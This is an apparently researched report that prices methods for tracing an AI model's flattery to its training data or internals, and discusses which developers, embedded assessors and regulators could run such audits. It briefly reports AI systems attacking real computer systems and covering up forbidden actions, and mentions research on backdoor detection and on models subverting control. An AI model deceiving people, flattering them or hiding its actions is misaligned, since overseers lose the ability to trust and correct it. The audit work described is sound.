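influence(i, φ) = −∇φᵀ (H + λI)⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇φ and ∇ℓᵢ are the gradients of φ and of the example's loss at the trained weights, H is the Hessian of the training loss, and λ is a small damping constant that makes the matrix invertible. Without H, the formula would measure the similarity of the two gradients. H reduces the contribution of directions in which the training loss rises steeply, because one example can't move the weights far along them.

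EK-FAC approximates H without building it. For a single token, the gradient of a layer's weights is the product of two vectors, the layer's inputs a and the gradient g of the loss with respect to its outputs. EK-FAC treats a and g as independent and ignores interactions between layers, so it needs only the averages of aaᵀ and ggᵀ. For a layer with 12,288 inputs and 12,288 outputs, these two matrices have 302 million entries in total.

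The work has two stages. In the fitting stage, the program runs a sample of training data forward and backward through the model to collect the two averages for each layer, and computes their eigenvectors. It then passes over the data again to measure the curvature along each resulting direction. In the scoring stage, the program computes ∇φ, divides its component along each direction by the curvature plus λ, and takes the dot product of the result with every training example's gradient.

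A developer can reuse the EK-FAC fit for any later question about the same model. Taking more draws reduces the random error in a BIF, but fitting EK-FAC on more data does not remove the error that comes from treating a layer's input activations (a) and output gradients (g) as independent. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* notes that EK-FAC handles only linear and convolutional layers.

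*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied EK-FAC to language models of up to 52 billion parameters, almost six times the size of the largest model in a published sampling run. The method required so much computation that the researchers used models smaller than the assistant whose answers they were studying. They found that influence patterns vary significantly with model size, and they were unsure how far their conclusions applied to the full-sized model.

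### The benchmark that favours the BIF

Kreer and colleagues timed the BIF and EK-FAC on the Pythia models, using four A100 GPUs. They measured the influence of 400 training sequences on 18 queries, with 2,000 draws for the BIF. On the largest models, the BIF was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC and used the same amount of GPU memory. On an image classifier with two million parameters, EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF, because fitting EK-FAC to such a small model takes little time.

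Most of the gap on the large models comes from fitting EK-FAC. Kreer and colleagues fitted it on a million examples to score 400. Fitting passes over the examples twice, so it takes as much arithmetic as training on two million. The BIF ran 418 sequences through the model at each of 2,000 draws, which takes as much arithmetic as training on 279,000 sequences, and its sampling steps added the equivalent of another 64,000. By this count, EK-FAC needed about six times as much arithmetic as the BIF.

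The remaining factor of about 17 must come from how the software ran. To avoid running out of memory, the researchers used an option that moves part of the EK-FAC calculation to the much slower CPU. If fitting time is proportional to the number of examples, fitting on 10,000 instead of a million would have made the two methods about equally fast. The researchers did not test how many examples an accurate fit needs.

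Newer attribution software is much faster than Kronfluence, the library Kreer and colleagues used for EK-FAC. In *dattri-LLM*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared their own library, also called dattri-LLM, with Kronfluence on four H200 GPUs. On a model with three billion parameters, dattri-LLM processed 116 training sequences per second, including fitting and scoring, while Kronfluence processed one. Kronfluence ran out of memory on the next larger model, but dattri-LLM ran EK-FAC on a model with 110 billion parameters at 5.6 sequences per second. Part of this speed comes from a coarser approximation, in which dattri-LLM compresses each layer's inputs and output gradients to 64 numbers before fitting.

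At that speed, the 100 million suspect tokens would take about 39 GPU-hours, or $120. The speed was measured on a model close in size to the one under audit, whereas no sampling run has been measured near that size. But Liu and colleagues tested accuracy only on models of up to seven billion parameters.

### When each method needs less arithmetic

Kreer and colleagues recommend the BIF for jobs with few queries, or for influences between individual tokens, and EK-FAC for jobs with many queries. Their compute formulas support this advice only under certain conditions. With K draws, n training examples and q queries, they give the BIF's compute as K(n + q) and EK-FAC's as the number of fitting examples plus nq, plus a term for computing the eigenvectors. Both totals are multiplied by the number of parameters.

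For a small set of training examples, the fitting step determines which method needs less arithmetic. With the benchmark's settings and a million fitting examples, the BIF needs less if the auditor compares fewer than about 2,900 sequences (training examples plus queries), and the benchmark had 418.

Scoring matters more for a large set of queries. The nq term is based on recomputing every training gradient for every query. In that case, EK-FAC's compute grows with the number of queries, while the BIF's hardly changes because one set of draws serves them all. Above about 670 queries, a BIF with 2,000 draws then takes less compute than EK-FAC, the reverse of the general recommendation.

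A program can avoid the recomputation by calculating each training gradient once and comparing it with all the queries before deleting it. Scoring then takes about as much arithmetic as one round of training on the data, while a BIF with 2,000 draws takes 667 times as much. But the query gradients are difficult to hold in memory. A full gradient of the 100-billion-parameter model takes up 200 GB in 16-bit numbers, so 1,000 of them would need 200 TB. An auditor who only wants the average effect on flattery can add the query gradients into one. If the auditor wants a separate result for each query, the program can compress the gradients instead. Li, Le and colleagues (2026) point out in *LoRIF* that the 2023 study of models up to 52 billion parameters already compressed its query gradients.

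Fitting EK-FAC on the 200,000 suspect examples would cost about $250 and scoring them $125, for a total of $375. Fitting on a million examples of the same length instead would raise the total to about $1,400. Even a BIF with only 400 draws would cost $19,000.

The fitted matrices take up more space than a BIF's loss traces. They came to 41 GiB for Pythia-2.8B, about 16 bytes per parameter. At that ratio, a model with 100 billion parameters would need 1.6 TB for its matrices.

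The BIF has advantages that these prices don't reflect. It can calculate the influence of every training token on every query token from the same loss traces, whereas EK-FAC would need a separate backward pass for each token. It also needs only the value of φ at each draw, not its gradient. So φ could be a judge's score for answers written by each altered model, although generating answers at 2,000 draws would add to the price. But for ranking whole training examples by their effect on a loss, the extra expense is hard to justify on present evidence, particularly because the BIF scored half as high as EK-FAC in the retraining test on Pythia-14M.

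### Storing the gradients

An auditor who expects many questions can store a compressed gradient for every training example. Each new question then requires only computing the query's gradient and searching the stored ones. The usual compression multiplies the gradient by a random matrix with far fewer rows than columns, which roughly preserves dot products.

The random matrix can itself be too large. It would take up 128 TB for a model with eight billion parameters and 4,000 numbers per stored gradient. *What is Your Data Worth to GPT?* (Choe, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) reduces this to about 1 GB with a method called LoGra, which avoids building the full gradient by compressing a layer's inputs and output gradients separately and then multiplying the results.

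Choe and colleagues tested LoGra on Llama 3 8B with a billion tokens of web text and a single A100. Its speed implies that building the index took about 59 hours. The index took up 3.5 TB, and scoring all the examples against 256 queries would take under two hours. They estimate that EK-FAC would need 11,300 hours for the same queries, because their version recomputes the training gradients for each small batch of queries. A BIF with 2,000 draws would take about 39,000 hours if it ran as efficiently as the indexing. At that rate, it would be faster than this version of EK-FAC above roughly 900 queries, but never faster than LoGra's index.

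In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar, which covers an entire pre-training corpus. They indexed all 365 million passages (160 billion tokens) used to train an eight-billion-parameter model. At 65,536 numbers per passage, the index took up 87 TB, which would cost about $1,700 a month to store at $20 per terabyte.

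Building such an index takes about as much compute as one pass of training over the corpus. For the model trained on 15 trillion tokens, that compute would cost about $19 million, and an index with TrackStar's storage per token would take up 8 PB. Few auditors could afford this, but sampling over the same corpus would cost $12.5 billion, more than 600 times as much.

TrackStar's results also show why keyword search is not enough. Chang and colleagues searched for the passages behind 5,415 factual answers. Keyword search was better at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more influence on the answers. To measure influence, the researchers took one further training step on each retrieved passage and recorded the change in the answer's probability. TrackStar's passages raised it by an average of 2.11 percentage points, compared with 0.83 for keyword search.

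Many influential passages support an answer indirectly. When the model completed a sentence about where Alemayehu Shumye died, it answered "Addis Ababa", and the most influential passage was about a professor with the same first name. The causes of flattery may be just as indirect. A search for sycophantic text would find examples that look like flattery, but the model could have learned the habit from customer-service replies that never disagree with anyone.

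### What compression costs in accuracy

Li and colleagues reduced storage further by approximating each compressed gradient as the product of two thin matrices. To compare this method, LoRIF, with others, they retrained GPT-2, a small language model, on random halves of its training data and scored each method's predictions much as in the Pythia-14M test. The times are for 487 queries and 233,000 training examples.

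| Method | Score | Set-up time | Time for all queries | Storage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC | 0.394 | 7 hours | 20 hours | 2 GiB |
| LoRIF, large index | 0.343 | 6 hours | 287 seconds | 511 GiB |
| LoGra | 0.312 | 37 minutes | 211 seconds | 575 GiB |
| LoRIF, small index | 0.207 | 48 minutes | 26 seconds | 17 GiB |

EK-FAC was the most accurate, and the indexes lost accuracy as they shrank. Gradient similarity, which leaves out the curvature, scored only 0.058 even with an index as large as LoGra's. It nearly matched EK-FAC in the Pythia-14M test, which used a fine-tuned model, whereas Li and colleagues trained theirs from scratch. Auditors can't assume that leaving out the curvature is safe. The comparison did not include the BIF.

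Li and colleagues also indexed 3.8 million fine-tuning examples for Apertus-70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The smaller of two LoRIF indexes took 186 hours to build on two H200s and occupied 334 GiB. Running a batch of 1,000 queries against it took under four minutes. Scaling from this build, I estimate that an index of the 100 million suspect tokens for the larger model would cost about $80, assuming every example in their index reached their 512-token limit.

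LoRIF's answers still need checking. Another AI model rated the top-ranked training example for each Apertus query on a relevance scale from 1 to 5, and LoRIF averaged 2.91. An example with low relevance may still have influenced the output, but the result is harder for an auditor to explain or act on.

*Follow the Gradient* (2026) applies LoRIF's storage format to a similar safety problem. It traces a loss of safe behaviour back to training documents by comparing each document's gradient with those of a target set. The gradients come from a reference model, and each is stored as 64 numbers per layer instead of 1,024. *Influcoder* (2026) trains a small text encoder to reproduce a larger model's influence rankings. The encoder processes examples 18 times faster than the fastest comparable substitute, so it would be a useful first filter for a corpus too large to index.

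### Retraining without the suspect data

The auditor can also test the effect of fine-tuning data directly by fine-tuning again. One round on all 100 million tokens costs about $125, so nearly 700 rounds would cost as much as the BIF run.

If the 200,000 examples come from 100 sources, leaving out each source in turn and retraining with five random seeds takes 500 runs and costs about $62,000. A first pass with one seed costs $12,000, and the auditor could then repeat only the runs for sources whose removal noticeably changes flattery. This method directly measures the effect of removing a source, without approximating the posterior or the curvature.

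Retraining can't rank 200,000 individual examples this way, and it can miss a cause that several sources share, since removing one source leaves the others in place. The best use of the money is probably to use EK-FAC or an index to pick a few thousand examples, then retrain without them. A BIF run would need the same check afterward.

If the developer kept records of the original fine-tuning, a method that follows the training path can be much more accurate. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 on 512 sequences, then replayed the run with each of 50 sequences left out in turn. AdamW-influence, a method of this kind that accounts for how the optimizer adapts its steps, predicted the resulting changes in loss with a correlation of 0.845. The replays kept everything else the same, which removes much of the randomness that makes ordinary retraining hard to predict. The method requires the optimizer's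 state to be saved during training, so it can't be used on a finished model without those records.

For pre-training data, retraining costs $19 million per attempt and is out of the question for most audits.

### Looking for flattery inside the model

None of these methods shows whether the model represents its own flattery. A sparse autoencoder, which splits the model's internal activity into features, can help show this. The auditor runs the flattering and frank answers through the model and looks for features that are active mainly in the flattering ones. To check whether such a feature contributes to the flattery, the auditor can suppress it and see whether the flattery stops, as SteerRM did with formatting.

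Training the autoencoders accounts for most of the cost. *Gemma Scope* (2024) describes a public set of more than 400 autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, with over 30 million features in total. The project used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3. At the speed assumed here, that share would take about 44,000 GPU-hours and cost $130,000. The project also saved about 20 pebibytes of the models' internal activity to disk. At $20 per terabyte, storing that data would cost $450,000 a month, so storage can cost more than computing, depending on how long the data is kept.

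Smaller projects can avoid storing the activity. *Llama Scope* (2024) generated it during training instead, which made it possible to train autoencoders for a model with eight billion parameters on one A100. However, the program may have to regenerate the same activity for each autoencoder. In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), training one autoencoder for a language model took about 24 hours on an A100, which costs roughly $100 at the $4 an hour that Choe and colleagues quote.

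An auditor may not have to train any sparse autoencoders. Google has released Gemma Scope 2, the successor to Gemma Scope, and a similar set called Qwen Scope exists for the Qwen models. But using somebody else's autoencoders requires knowing how they prepared the data. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that Qwen Scope filters out unusually large activations without specifying the threshold, so the researchers had to try three.

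A proprietary frontier model needs its own autoencoder. An autoencoder with a million features, placed halfway through the model and trained on eight billion tokens, would cost about $1,700 for generating the activity and about $2,600 for training. This assumes the activity consists of 12,288 numbers per token. Saving the activity before training would take 197 TB. Once the autoencoder exists, running all 2,000 answers through the model costs less than a dollar.

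The auditor could also spend about $42 to search the 100 million suspect tokens for examples that activate a flattery feature. This would find data that the model processes similarly to flattery, but, as with the keyword search, it wouldn't show that this data is the cause.

### Linear probes

A linear probe is a much simpler tool, a weighted sum of the numbers at one place in the model, with weights chosen to separate two kinds of labelled examples. Here the auditor can use the flattering and frank answers as the two kinds. Collecting the numbers costs about 40 cents and fitting the probe takes seconds, but writing and checking good examples costs far more.

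Running the probe takes about 25,000 operations per token, compared with 200 billion for the model itself, so a developer could run it on every conversation. An autoencoder with a million features takes about a million times as many operations as the probe if the program computes every feature.

A probe detects only what its examples define, so if the flattering answers are also warmer or longer, it may detect warmth or length instead. The auditor can test for this with answers that are warm but frank, and with cold answers that agree with whatever the user believes. Success on these would show only that the information is present in the model's activity. Testing whether the model uses it to decide what to write again takes an experiment that changes the activity.

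Susceptibilities of individual components come closer to answering this part of the question than a BIF does, because they show which attention heads respond to flattering text. But covering all 6,400 heads would cost about $3.2 million, and somebody would still have to interpret the resulting pattern of responses.

The detector built by Keenan and colleagues is another way to use posterior sampling here, and it needs no training data. It would test whether flattering answers rely on the same internal mechanisms as a trusted set of frank answers. Keenan and colleagues argue that it works because a hidden mechanism has to use directions in the weights that barely affect normal answers. The detector is therefore better suited to backdoors than to flattery, which probably shares many of its mechanisms with ordinary politeness.

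### Descriptions in words

Other tools translate a model's internal activity into text. In one design, developers fine-tune a copy of the model to take the original's activity as part of its input and answer questions about it, such as "Does the assistant think the user's poem is good?" They train the copy on cases where they already know the answer.

Fine-tuning this model on a billion tokens would cost about $1,250. Text generation is less efficient than training and might run at a tenth of the speed, so a 500-token description would cost about a fifth of a cent. Describing all 2,000 answers would cost about $4. These estimates are based on assumed sizes, and a developer might need several attempts to build a tool that works.

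An auditor can use such a tool without a hypothesis about a particular feature or direction. A report that the model judged a poem to be poor while praising it would come much closer to answering the original question than a list of features. However, a language model writes the description, so it can be fluent and wrong. The copy might guess from the subject of the conversation that the answer is flattering, without reading anything about the model's own judgement. To check for this, the auditor should test whether the tool's descriptions change when the text stays the same but the internal activity differs, for example after suppressing a feature.

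### Behavioural audits by AI agents

In a behavioural audit, one AI model plays the user in conversations with the audited model, and a third model scores them. To test for flattery, the simulated user can submit the same essay twice, once as its own work and once as a rival's, and compare the feedback. It can also state a false opinion and see whether the audited model abandons a correct answer.

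A thousand conversations, with each of the three models processing 20,000 tokens per conversation, would take 60 million tokens and cost $600 at an assumed average price of $10 per million. If the audited model flatters in 10% of the conversations, the estimate has a margin of error of about two percentage points. That is accurate enough to compare two versions of a model, provided the scoring model can detect flattery and does not score it favourably.

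A behavioural audit requires only sending the model messages. It can't identify the training data or the internal mechanism, but every other method here depends on its results. The prompts that define φ, the labels for a probe and the answers compared using an autoencoder must all come from cases where the flattery happens. A developer with a small budget should therefore pay for the behavioural audit first.

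### The prices side by side

The prices and storage figures in this table are calculations for the example above. The prices leave out staff, labelling and trial runs. The last column gives figures that researchers reported for their own models. "First" covers set-up and the first 1,000 prompts, and "Next" covers another 1,000 prompts on the same model.

| Method | First (calculated) | Next (calculated) | Storage (calculated) | Published figure (reported) |
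|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIF, 2,000 draws | $87,000 | $3,300 if the chains replay exactly | 400 GB | About 2,000 GPU-hours for susceptibilities on a 9-billion-parameter model |
| EK-FAC | $375 | $125 | 1.6 TB | 41 GiB of fitted matrices for 2.8 billion parameters |
| Gradient index | $80 to $125 | $2 | 19 to 75 GB | 87 TB for 160 billion tokens |
| Retraining without each of 100 sources, five seeds | $62,000 | $210 | 100 TB | – |
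| Sparse autoencoder, one layer | $4,300 | Under $1 | 52 GB | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute for more than 400 autoencoders |
| Linear probe | Under $1 | Under $1 | 50 KB | – |
| Activity-to-text tool | $1,250 | $5 | 200 GB | – |
| Behavioural audit | $600 | $600 | Under 1 GB | – |

The methods also differ in the access they need and in what they can show.

| Method | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
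| BIF, EK-FAC or gradient index | Weights and training data | A ranking of training examples by estimated influence on flattery |
| Retraining | Training data, starting weights and the training set-up | The measured effect of removing a source |
| Sparse autoencoder or probe | Internal activity | Signs that the model represents flattery |
| Activity-to-text tool | Internal activity, and weights to fine-tune a copy | A description that needs checking |
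| Behavioural audit | Ability to send messages | How often the model flatters, and in which situations |

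## Who could run it: developers, embedded assessors and outside auditors

A posterior-sampling run requires the model's weights, software that can compute gradients through them, and a cluster with almost as much memory as training needs. The operator also needs a loss that suits the model, representative text to compute it on, and the training documents being investigated, as well as someone who can tune the sampler and notice when a chain has failed. A well-funded organisation can rent the hardware and hire the people, but only the developer of a closed model can supply its weights and training data.

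### What a run costs a developer

On a model with 100 billion active parameters, the run with 2,000 draws over 100 million tokens would occupy a cluster of 100,000 GPUs for 17 minutes. In practice, a developer would set aside a small part of the cluster for a day or so, delaying another project. The developer could also move the measurement passes to the machines that serve customers when demand is low, if the serving software can report the loss on a given text and load new weights for each draw.

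Staff time probably costs more than the computing. Suppose two engineers need three months to add a sampler to the developer's training software and find settings that work. At an assumed $600,000 a year each, including overheads, their time costs $300,000, more than three times the price of the computing. Later runs can reuse the software, but the first one takes the engineers away from other work they could do.

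Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly at a full account of how networks work, but now favours research likely to help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the outputs may miss problems. Another is that AI systems, including Anthropic's own, have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needs to find out why.

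The first reason favours monitors that inspect a model's internal activity while it works, and posterior sampling is far too slow for that. Sampling suits the second reason better, since finding the root cause of a behaviour can mean finding the training data that produced it. But Lindsey adds that these investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which a ranking of training examples can't show. When the question does concern data, the team can get a ranking from EK-FAC for a few hundred dollars. Anthropic would have the most reason to use sampling after an incident whose cause EK-FAC had missed.

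Google DeepMind's interpretability team made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems, with experiments to measure progress. The BIF's retraining test would meet that standard at little cost.

These priorities are only indirect evidence of what frontier developers think of the method. The largest published runs came from elsewhere, mainly Resolution, Timaeus and university groups.

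### Assessors inside the labs

Since October 2026, a few outsiders have worked inside the companies with more access than evaluators usually get. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions.

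METR's older terms were much more restrictive. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic had the right to block publication but did not do so, and it redacted nothing.

METR may be unable to run a sampler even with employee-like access. A developer worried about theft presumably stops most of its own employees from loading its best model into programs they wrote. METR would need permission to do that and a share of a training cluster. Anthropic describes the arrangement as deep access to information it can't publish, and gives compute and training information as examples of commercially sensitive material. METR's staff may therefore learn a lot about the training data, but it is unclear whether they can compute a gradient.

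OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November 2026 (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). They are METR; Apollo Research, which studies whether models scheme against their developers; the nonprofit lab Transluce; and the interpretability company Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a description of the resources on offer, which include model checkpoints, source code and training data. These are most of what a run needs, but each assessor gets only what OpenAI thinks that assessor's task requires. The table shows how much detail the public descriptions give.

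| Assessor | Weights and gradients | Training data | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Unclear | Probably some information | Unclear |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints; gradients unclear | Relevant data | Enough for independent tests |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Model internals; gradients unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| METR at OpenAI | Output from checkpoints of one training run; gradients unclear | Answers the model wrote during that run | Within agreed resources |
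| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models; neither weights nor gradients in the published terms | Transcripts from training runs | OpenAI pays |

METR's agreement with OpenAI gives it access that includes "sampling relevant checkpoints". This almost certainly means having saved models write text, rather than drawing altered copies of their weights, which posterior sampling requires.

Goodfire is probably the closest to being able to run a sampling chain. Its researchers will analyse model internals, so they need software that records a model's activity as it runs. Adding a backward pass to that software is a smaller step than starting with only chat access. Goodfire will publish some of its findings, but their main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work.

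Apollo Research has the best arrangement for studying how a behaviour developed. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the final checkpoint come too late, since a model can do harm inside the company long before release. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo describes a team of six that will work at OpenAI for four months and examine, among other things, whether training rewards a model for trying to subvert control. Susceptibilities at several checkpoints would bear on that question, if OpenAI let the team compute them.

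Transluce's pilot with OpenAI lasts only six weeks. The computing for one run takes days, but a team that first had to adapt a sampler to unfamiliar training code would probably use up the six weeks before it had a sample it could trust. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive than what Altman promised.

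Transluce's staff can ask for more access during the pilot, and Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. An assessor with these terms could request a sampling run, and the public would learn whether the developer approved it. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow up with a broader assessment in early 2027, which would be a more realistic time to ask.

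### Tracing behaviour to reinforcement learning

METR has set out what outside researchers should investigate after an AI agent misbehaves. One question, The Decoder reports, is whether they can trace the behaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs that reinforced it. METR thinks investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and have deep access to training data. A full investigation could take weeks or months.

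Reinforcement learning has no fixed text to imitate, so it isn't obvious what a BIF run should measure. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, an update raises the log-probability of each answer in proportion to its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the average. This has the same effect as training on the answer as ordinary text, weighted by its advantage, which is negative for a below-average answer. An assessor could therefore put recorded answers in the measurement set, calculate the BIF of each one on the misbehaviour, and multiply it by the answer's advantage.

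The result would be a rough estimate of whether rewarding that answer made the misbehaviour more likely. It would be rough because it describes small changes around the final weights, whereas the model wrote the early answers with different weights, and because developers use more complicated updates than the one assumed here. The idea needs a test on a small model with a planted fault before an assessor spends scarce time on it. METR's agreement with OpenAI covers the answers from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, which are the right kind of data, but METR would also need the rewards and a way to run the chains.

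### What an assessor could publish

An assessor who completed a run might not be able to publish the most useful results. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is an early example. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers.

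A susceptibility run ranks training documents, and Anthropic calls this kind of training information commercially sensitive. Readers might therefore learn that a certain kind of data had caused a fault without seeing the documents or the numbers. They could not then check whether the ranking was stable, and that check matters more than usual for this method.

OpenAI's terms have a similar effect. OpenAI can ask Transluce to redact intellectual property and other non-public information, and Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete report goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But METR and Transluce both negotiated the right to explain when redactions affected their conclusions.

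### Outside auditors and open models

An auditor with an ordinary text interface can't do posterior sampling, because the method requires changing the model's weights and measuring how the loss fluctuates. Some interfaces also return token probabilities, which can be used to calculate the loss at the trained weights but not how it varies as the weights change. A fine-tuning service does change the weights, but customers normally can't add noise at each step or pull the weights back towards their starting point.

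Open-weight models remove this obstacle, and some are very large. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion parameters, with 32 billion active for each token. The run with 2,000 draws over 100 million tokens would take about 9,200 GPU-hours for this model at training speed, or 43,000 at the speed of the LLC estimate for Pythia-6.9B.

Public research clusters can handle a run of this size. Isambard-AI, a British government-funded machine in Bristol, has 5,448 GH200 chips, each with 96 GB of GPU memory. One chain would need about 150 of them, less than 3% of the machine, not counting memory for activations. Those 150 chips would finish the run in two and a half days at training speed, or twelve days at the slower speed. Researchers usually have to apply for time, and approval may take longer than the run.

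The training data are harder to get. Moonshot AI, like most developers of open-weight models, has not released the data for Kimi K2. An auditor can still measure any public text, but the result doesn't show that the model learned anything from it.

Apertus-70B avoids this problem. Its Swiss developers trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, using the public supercomputer Alps, and released what others need to reconstruct the data. The same run would take about 20,000 GPU-hours on Apertus, which has almost eight times as many parameters as the Gemma reward model. One chain would fit in the memory of 11 GH200s, again not counting activations. Li and colleagues have already built a LoRIF index of its fine-tuning data, so an independent group could compare the two methods on the same examples and retrain to see which was right, without needing any developer's permission.

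Some nonprofits could easily afford the computing. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and even the pessimistic estimate of $600,000 for a model with 100 billion active parameters is under 1% of that. Resolution has both the money and the most experience with the method. A university group with a grant of a few hundred thousand dollars would depend on public machines.

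People who can do the work are scarcer. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access in embedded assessment generally. Both are needed when a sampler's results change with its settings.

### What the European Commission can demand

A public body with legal powers doesn't have to rely on a developer's goodwill. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Article 91 lets it request a provider's technical documentation and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The documentation must cover the training data and training compute, so the Commission could get most of the numbers it needs to estimate what a run would cost.

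Under Article 92, if that information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can request access "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

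The wording doesn't mention weights or gradients. "Further appropriate technical means" could reasonably include letting experts run a sampler on a secure machine at the provider's site, but a provider could reply that ordinary queries would answer the Commission's question. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could name something that only a sampling run would reveal, and the published results don't yet include a clear example.

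It is also doubtful that the Act obliges a provider to do such a run for the Commission. Providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them using standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. Posterior sampling has no standard protocol, and researchers still disagree about whether its chains stay near the trained weights. The Act also excludes research, testing and development on models before they reach the market, so the Commission may have trouble getting access to the internal models that embedded assessors can examine.

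### Auditing from loss traces alone

A developer that won't let outsiders touch its weights could run the chains itself and release only the loss traces. This scheme is a proposal based on how a run works, not an existing programme, although Anthropic has tried something close to one of its checks.

The auditor chooses the sampler's settings and supplies the test answers. The developer adds its training documents under code numbers, runs the chains, and hands over the table of losses, which is 800 MB for 200,000 documents and 2,000 draws. The auditor calculates the covariances and asks to read only the highest-ranked documents, perhaps in a secure room at the developer's office.

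This protects the weights, whereas releasing the draws would expose them, because each draw is a slightly damaged copy of the model and almost as useful to a thief as the original. Loss traces can leak information too. Token-by-token losses are the model's log-probabilities, which a competitor could use to train an imitation, and an unusually low loss on a book suggests that the developer trained on it. The developer can remove most of this information by averaging the losses over each text and subtracting the text's loss at the trained weights, which leaves the covariances between whole texts unchanged.

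The auditor has to trust that the developer started the chains from the model it sells, listed all the training documents, including any embarrassing ones, and put true numbers in the table. A developer that wanted to hide a document's influence could replace its trace with random noise, which would correlate with nothing and place the document near the middle of the ranking. An auditor who checked only the top-ranked documents would miss this.

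Fixed random seeds let an auditor check the table. The auditor picks the seeds, and the developer publishes cryptographic hashes of the trained weights and the finished table before anyone checks the results. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes, so the developer can't replace either file later without being detected. The auditor then picks one draw at random, and someone re-creates it and measures every document again. On the model with 100 billion active parameters, re-creating the draw costs at most about $600, and measuring 100 million tokens costs about $42. A trace made of noise would almost certainly fail to match the new measurements.

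Someone other than the developer has to carry out this check, or at least watch it, because a developer left alone could return the same false numbers. An embedded assessor would be a suitable witness, as would an expert whom the Commission appoints under Article 92. The witness would confirm that the hashed weights belong to the model on sale, and would need much less time and skill than someone running the whole diagnostic. Since a long replay may not match exactly, the developer should save the chain's full state at intervals and restart from the last saved state before the chosen draw.

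Cryptography might eventually replace some of this supervision. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* page lists a project titled "Progress on provable inference for large language models". If a developer could prove, with little compute, that a particular set of weights produced a particular output, the proof could cover the measurement passes, which are ordinary inference. It would not cover the sampling steps, because they also involve gradients and weight updates.

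Without a witness, the auditor can still check the developer's work. It can submit the same text twice under different names, and the two traces should be identical apart from rounding. It can also submit its own copies of public web pages that the developer probably trained on, to get their traces even if the developer left those pages off its list.

For a stronger trap, a trusted third party adds a few dozen documents to the training data before fine-tuning. The documents teach the model a harmless invented fact, and the team that will run the sampler isn't told about them. They should rank near the top for a question about that fact. If they are missing from the table, the developer's list is incomplete. If they are present but rank low, either the method has failed or someone has altered the traces. An invented fact is easy to trace, though, so success wouldn't show that the method can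 find the causes of something as diffuse as flattery.

To test auditors, one team at Anthropic worked behind a strict information barrier to train a model with a deliberate defect. It then gave the model and a representative part of its training data to four other teams, who had to work out what was wrong. Repeating the exercise with loss traces in place of the model would show how much less auditors can find without access to the weights.

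Repeating the chains with new seeds mainly tests the sampler. With 400 independent draws in each set, two estimates of the same weak correlation typically differ by about 0.07, and much larger differences throughout the table mean that the result is too unstable to use. Agreement is weaker evidence that the developer is honest, because a developer that ran every chain on a cleaned-up model would also get consistent results. To check for this, the auditor can ask for the unadjusted starting losses on a few hundred texts and compare them with the token probabilities from the public interface, if the developer offers them. The two should agree closely if they come from the same model and use the same prompt format.
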